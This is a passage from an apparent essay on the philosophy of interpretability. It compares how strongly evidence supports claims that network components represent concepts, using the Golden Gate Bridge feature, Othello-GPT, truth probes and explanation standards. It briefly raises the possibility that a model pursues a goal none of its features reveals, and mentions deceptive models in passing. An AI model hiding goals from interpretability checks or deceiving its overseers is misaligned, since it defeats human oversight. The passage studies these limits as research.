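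Smith argues that it is unclear what counts as one meaning, since "dog" could be a simple concept or a combination of breeds. A program that repeats a step ten times needs a counter, and a network might contain one too, but examining the texts that activate the counter would reveal little because it stands for nothing in the text. Smith also holds that a feature's meaning is its use in the network, which may differ from one circuit to another. The copying features that Hoang and colleagues studied fit this view better than they fit any list of topics.

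Smith's most serious concern is that a system can know something without any part of it representing that knowledge. The philosopher Daniel Dennett called this tacit representation. When AlphaZero, a program that plays chess, prefers one move to another after searching 200 moves ahead, the reasons may be spread over the whole search, so no feature has to contain them. A model could likewise pursue a goal that none of its features represents, and a complete list of those features would then omit the goal.

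Hu and colleagues' theorem doesn't answer this doubt, because it assumes that activations are sums of atoms. Their finding that most human concepts need several atoms also supports Smith's position on single meanings. But their results, like the rest of the evidence, fit the weak version of the hypothesis well. Smith grants that features may be perfectly good for finding examples of worrying behaviour, but they are a poor basis for guaranteeing that there is none.

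### The five questions for both mappings

For the Golden Gate Bridge feature, the questions have separate answers for the autoencoder and for the label.

| Question | From activations to the feature | From the feature to "Golden Gate Bridge" |
|---|---|---|
| What is the literal property? | The list of activations at one position | The feature's strength for each input, and its effect on the output |
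| What is the mapping? | The encoder's formula for the feature's strength | A high strength means that the input concerns the bridge; the meaning of a low one is unclear |
| What fixes it? | Training that rewards accurate and sparse reconstruction | The inputs that activate the feature most, and whoever describes them |
| What would have shown it wrong? | Equally good results from a random encoder or an untrained model | A strong response to other bridges, or none to descriptions that leave out the name |
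| Which rival fits as well? | Another set of features with an equally good reconstruction | "San Francisco landmarks", unless tests on other landmarks rule it out |

As the third row shows, the feature here came from a separate network and a reader chose its label, whereas training shaped the curve detectors and the Othello board inside the networks that use them. Neither the feature nor the label was chosen based on what Claude's later layers do with the activations. Turning the feature up provides some evidence about what those layers do, and is the main reason to think that the label describes something in Claude and not only in the autoencoder.

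## General standards proposed for such claims, compared across the cases

The evidence that a feature in Claude represents a bridge is very different from the evidence that an addition network represents an angle, so it is hard to say which claim has more support. Several authors have proposed general standards that would apply to both.

### Four conditions on an explanation

*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) sets four conditions for a mechanistic explanation. It must be about the model itself, not the software around it, such as the rule that picks a word from the model's probabilities. It must refer to real entities. It must trace a chain of causes from input to output without gaps, and a test must be able to prove it wrong. Someone who says a pen fell off a desk because the ether pushed a bottle into it traces causes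 but refers to something that doesn't exist. Someone who says a cube is heavy because it is made of tungsten atoms refers to real things but leaves out the causal steps.

The circuit that completes a sentence with the right name nearly meets all four conditions, but it failed the completeness test, so the chain probably has gaps. The label "Golden Gate Bridge" could fail a test, but it traces no causes, because it describes which texts activate a feature and not how the text leads the model to activate it.

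The requirement of real entities is the hardest to apply. Every direction is a real weighted sum of activations, whether or not it means anything, and even the contrived maps that matched untrained networks to an algorithm were functions of real activations. Ayonrinde and Jaburi concede that there may be no direct test of whether a feature is real. They adapt an argument from Hilary Putnam, who held that the success of science would be a miracle if its theories weren't at least roughly true. They argue that if a researcher's explanation correctly predicts the activations at every layer, it probably matches the network's real structure.

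This argument works only where success would otherwise be unlikely. Large non-linear maps fitted even networks with random weights, so a high score from such a map is not surprising. The clock formula also fitted a pizza network fairly well. The argument is more convincing for the angles in the addition network, where a short formula predicts the readings for every input.

### Matching every step

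Wang and colleagues called their circuit faithful if its output stayed close to the whole model's. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call this behavioural faithfulness, and ask for something stronger. Suppose an explanation E predicts activations sᵢ at layer i, where the network M actually has xᵢ. E is explanatorily faithful to M, over a given set of inputs, to the extent that

sᵢ ≈ xᵢ at every layer i

The difference matters in the equality network, where swaps ruled out an algorithm even though it always gave the right answer. Ayonrinde and Jaburi cite the account of modular addition as an explanation that is faithful in their sense. They note that some other explanations match the model less closely layer by layer, and that substituting them for part of the model's computation changes its performance.

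Faithfulness can't be the only standard, because a complete record of the network's arithmetic matches every activation exactly but explains almost nothing. Ayonrinde and Jaburi reject such a record as neither concise nor illuminating. Their definition also never mentions concepts. Relabelling the numbers in the addition network leaves the predicted activations unchanged, so faithfulness supports a claim about what the network computes but doesn't establish what the quantities stand for.

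Ayonrinde and Jaburi also hold that each network has a single ideal explanation in terms of its internal structures. This is hard to reconcile with the XOR network, where thousands of readings fitted the same activations. But they accept that the best explanation for a person depends on that person's concepts and purposes. A researcher who uses a sparse autoencoder, for example, already assumes that features are sparse and linear, and one who chooses the TopK version also assumes that weakly active features are seldom important.

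### Choosing between explanations

The companion paper *Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) begins with two research groups that analysed the same algorithmic task and proposed incompatible mechanisms for the same model, both of which seemed valid. The paper proposes choosing between such explanations by their explanatory virtues, which are properties that make an explanation more likely to be true. It gives the most weight to simplicity, fruitfulness (success on data not used to build the explanation), and being hard to vary.

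An explanation is hard to vary if no small change to it would raise the score

log Acc(E) − k(E)

where Acc(E) is the probability that the explanation gives to the observed data and k(E) is its complexity. This helps with researchers who amend a mapping after every surprise. Suppose "the neuron detects curves" has a complexity of 10 bits and gives the observed activations a probability of 2⁻³⁰. With logarithms to base 2, its score is −40. Adding "and hair" costs another 6 bits. If only a few pictures contain hair, the probability might rise to 2⁻²⁸, and the score falls to −44, so the amendment is an excuse. If hair is common and the probability rises to 2⁻¹⁵, the score improves to −31, and the researchers should accept that they were wrong about the neuron.

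The verdict depends on how one measures complexity. "Curves and hair" counts as more complex because English has no single word for it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi measure the length of an explanation against a background theory, and they consider the right measure of simplicity an open question. Considering the whole network helps somewhat. "Belongs to the player about to move" is a longer phrase than "black", but it makes the overall description of Othello-GPT shorter because one set of rules then covers both players.

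Another virtue, co-explanation, rewards an explanation that covers several observations together:

log [P(x₁, x₂, … | E) / (P(x₁ | E) × P(x₂ | E) × …)]

Two curve neurons might each be active in half of all pictures, with exactly one active at a time. An explanation that includes this pattern gives each neuron's observed state a probability of ½, and the product is ¼. But it gives the observed pair a probability of ½, which is twice the product and so a gain of one bit per picture. Separate labels for the two neurons would miss this gain. Ayonrinde and Jaburi find that research on circuits generally neglects co-explanation because it treats each task separately. They also worry that explanations from sparse autoencoders are too easy to vary, since some features improve the reconstruction but hardly affect the model's output.

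They think more highly of compact proofs, in which researchers turn an explanation into a program that proves a minimum accuracy for the network. Researchers can always prove the exact accuracy on a finite task by running every input, but a good explanation allows a much shorter proof of a bound nearly as high. Nobody yet knows how to get a useful bound this way for large models with a lot of superposition.

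### The kind of evidence and the kind of claim

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that many interpretability claims go further than the experiments behind them. They use the three-level ladder of causation from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, and illustrate it with a model that refuses harmful requests.

| Level | Question | What a positive result supports |
|---|---|---|
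| Association | Do these activations predict whether the model refuses? | Refusal is readable from this layer |
| Intervention | Does changing them change how often it refuses? | The change affects refusal under the tested conditions |
| Counterfactual | Would a different activation have made it refuse this request, which it answered? | The change would have worked in this one case |

Evidence at one level doesn't justify a claim at a higher one. In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 papers, Joshi and colleagues found that readers could interpret about half as stronger than the evidence supported. They inferred each claim's level from its verb and placed "encodes" at the counterfactual level, a placement many researchers would dispute. They attribute the mismatch between claims and evidence to unsettled terminology rather than unreliable findings.

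The ladder classifies several of the cases correctly. A probe could read depth from the bracket transformers, but deleting the direction it found did not impair their performance, so the probe alone supported only an association. Patching showed that the name mover heads affect the answer, but not that they are necessary, since other heads can take over.

An experiment at the right level can still fail to settle the question, as happened with the learned direction in GPT-2's MLP. Joshi and colleagues treat this as a problem of identifiability, meaning whether the evidence supports only one answer or fits a whole class of answers equally well. If the sentiment of the example texts always changes with their topic, no analysis of those texts can distinguish a direction for sentiment from one for topic. The sentences with only two names, Mary and John, had the same flaw.

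The purpose determines how narrow the class of mappings must be. Researchers who want to separate refusals from other answers only need a mapping that preserves a flat boundary between them, but those who want to edit one fact without changing others need to isolate individual features.

Joshi and colleagues consider counterfactual claims largely unverifiable without controlled supervision. This seems too pessimistic for claims about activations, because a researcher can rerun the same request through a fixed network with one activation changed. Counterfactuals about concepts are harder to test, such as whether the model would have refused if it had taken the request to be harmful. The researcher would first have to know which activations amount to taking a request to be harmful, so the experiment would assume the mapping between activations and concepts that it was supposed to support.

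### Standards for a belief

A claim that a model believes something needs further standards because beliefs, unlike curves, have logical relations to one another. In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, the philosophers Daniel Herrmann and Benjamin Levinstein propose accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use as criteria. A representation can satisfy each to a greater or lesser degree.

Accuracy means that the readings are mostly right about matters on which the model should have true beliefs. Azaria and Mitchell's truth probes seemed to meet this criterion on data that contained sentences such as "Paris is the capital of France" but no negations. When Levinstein and Herrmann added negated sentences to a set of common facts, accuracy fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%, even for probes trained on some other negated sentences. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of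 Language Models*, suggest that the probes detected something closer to "is a simple, positive sentence found on Wikipedia".

A coherence test would have exposed this problem without anyone knowing the facts. If a probe gives "Paris is in France" a probability of 0.9 and "Paris is not in France" a probability of 0.8, the two add up to 1.7 instead of 1. Researchers can also test coherence on questions nobody can answer. For example, the probabilities that the number of stars in the Milky Way is even and that it is odd should add up to 1. But a probe that tracked truth in a completely described fictional world would be just as coherent as one that tracked actual truth. Herrmann and Levinstein therefore think coherence alone is not enough to identify belief.

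Uniformity requires one method of reading beliefs to work across topics. The evidence so far is mildly unfavourable, because other researchers found different truth directions for affirmative and negated statements about cities. Herrmann and Levinstein admit that this criterion is partly about convenience. A better method might find one pattern where today's probes find several, and the representation would then count as uniform although the network had not changed.

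The last criterion, use, requires the model to rely on the representation as one would rely on a belief. If researchers push the activations for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsehood and the model stops recommending an umbrella for a walk in the rain, that is evidence of use. Predictions are harder to make here than for grammar, because true beliefs help both honest and deceptive models, which will give different answers.

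The Othello board does better on these criteria than the truth probes, because probing and editing the Othello network already provide good evidence of accuracy and use. Coherence would require that two lists of moves leading to the same board give the same readings. Since the probes classify about 99.6% of squares correctly, the readings for a square should agree at least 99.2% of the time on average. Networks share a board representation across variants of the rules, which is a limited kind of uniformity.

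The accuracy criterion makes it harder to find a model's mistakes. Herrmann and Levinstein start from questions on which the model is probably right, much as an interpreter of an unknown language starts by assuming that its speakers can tell when it is raining. If the model had a systematic false belief about one of those questions, researchers might mistake it for a fault in the probe.

### The eight cases side by side

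| Case | Literal property | Mapping | What fixes it | What would show it wrong | Rival that fits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Water machine | Flow through a pipe | Litres stand for money | Its users' decision | Nothing inside the machine | Water as students |
| Curve neuron | Activation and effect on later neurons | High values mean a curve at one angle | Training and neighbouring neurons | No response to drawn curves | A curve with short lines across it |
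| Othello square | Three readings and their effects | The highest gives "mine", "yours" or empty | Training, later use and the rules | Failed edits, or errors on new games | A property of the list of moves |
| Trained equality network | Eight rotated coordinates | Their values mean "same" or "different" | Inputs, later layers and the chosen algorithm | Swaps with the wrong effect | Sameness only for objects like those tested |
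| Name mover head | Where it attends and what it adds | Its output stands for a name | Training and the head's weights | A low rate of copying | Any token it attends to |
| Untrained language model | Coordinates of a non-linear map | Their values mean ABAB or ABBA | The search alone | Failure on new names, which occurred | A separate rule for each name |
| Addition network | Readings along two directions | Cosine and sine of an angle | Training, output weights and token labels | A poor fit to the waves | Every number relabelled |
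| Golden Gate Bridge feature | Strength for each input | High values mean the bridge | The autoencoder's training and a reader | A response to other bridges | San Francisco landmarks |

The fourth column separates the cases most clearly. For the water machine and the untrained model, a decision or a search fixes the mapping, so the mapping is little evidence of what the object does by itself. The claims about the curve neuron, the Othello square and the addition network have much better support from training and later use, and researchers also ran tests that could have counted against these claims. The claim about the bridge feature has intermediate support, because Claude's training shaped the activations but not the feature or its name.

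Every case has an entry in the last column. An experiment could distinguish a name from any other token, or the bridge from other landmarks, but no experiment inside the network could distinguish between the two labellings of the numbers, or between a fact about the Othello board and the matching fact about the list of moves.

The best-supported mappings mostly come from small networks with one exactly defined task. This is partly because small networks are easier to test, and partly because the rules of Othello and arithmetic define what counts as an error. Most of what a language model does has no comparable standard.

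### What the claim commits someone to

Even people who agree about all of this evidence can disagree about what it means to say that a component represents a concept.

Realists hold that the component represents the concept whether or not anyone describes it that way. Their best argument is that representations explain robust behaviour, which persists when conditions change slightly. Yetman borrows Nicholas Shea's example of a squirrel that keeps finding its way to a bird feeder. A physical account of its movements would differ for each set of conditions, but a single account based on the squirrel's goal and its sense of the surroundings covers them all. A board representation likewise provides a single explanation of why edits to Othello-GPT worked on thousands of positions, including impossible ones. Neuroscientists explain navigation in similar terms, and Richmond defends a realist account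 of such explanations.

The main difficulty for realists is saying which concept the component represents. Yetman's conditions leave open whether a language model represents features of the world or only features of text. Millière and Buckner answer the disjunction problem by appealing to the function that a state acquired through learning, which lets researchers test errors that a network makes unprompted. For example, a model might produce a plural verb for a singular subject. If a probe classifies the subject as plural, and moving the activations towards "singular" corrects the verb, the model probably misrepresented the subject.

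This test assumes that the state has the function of tracking grammatical number. It is more controversial to say that a state has the function of tracking things outside language, because training a model to predict the next word seems to reward it only for tracking text. Millière and Buckner report an argument that later training on human preferences can supply this function, since it rewards factual accuracy. One odd consequence would be that a direction could switch from representing patterns of words to representing a bridge while its activations hardly changed.

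Instrumentalists avoid the question by treating "represents" as shorthand for what a component lets people predict and control. Their best argument is that many practical successes didn't depend on a theory of content. Joshi and colleagues mention chess grandmasters who improved by learning concepts from an AI system, and directions that make a model refuse requests. They also discuss a pragmatic programme that Neel Nanda and others proposed in 2025, which judges interpretability by results on well-chosen practical tasks. A realist could adopt that programme too, but it especially suits instrumentalists, because under it two readings with the same predictions are equally good.

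It is hard to know in advance where a useful description will stop being useful. Edits to what a model says about a fact can fail when someone rephrases the question, and probes built on sparse autoencoders can fail on new kinds of data. Joshi and colleagues reply to the pragmatists that success on a practical task supports wider conclusions only if it rules out internal mechanisms that would succeed at the task but fail at the real goal. Before anyone tested the probe on negated sentences, "this probe tracks truth" and "this probe tracks familiar positive sentences" were equally useful descriptions. The test lets an instrumentalist say that the second was better, but anyone already relying on the probe needed to know that before the test.

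On an interpretation-based view, a component represents a concept relative to a stated mapping, much as the water machine represents an economy on the DEKI account. (Philosophers also use "interpretationism" for the view that a system has beliefs if attributing them best explains its behaviour, which needs no mapping from activations.) The best argument for the interpretation-based view is that it explains how more than one reading can be correct. One person can describe an Othello position by colour and another by ownership without contradiction, provided each states the mapping. The view also fits Ayonrinde and Jaburi's point that the right level of precision depends on the interpreter's goal.

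Its main difficulty is that mappings are as easy to find for neurons as they were for the water machine. Defenders therefore have to restrict which mappings count, and the obvious restrictions come from how the network was trained, how later parts of it use the neurons' activity, and the results of interventions. A realist can then object that these facts alone determine what the neurons represent, and that the mapping is only a useful way to record them.

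The two views still differ over rival interpretations that no experiment can separate. In the addition network, a realist must either find a fact that favours one labelling, such as the numbers that people assigned to the tokens, or accept that the content is partly indeterminate. On the interpretation-based view, each labelling is correct relative to its own mapping. The dispute does not affect the next step in studying the bridge feature, which is to run Claude on texts about Alcatraz.
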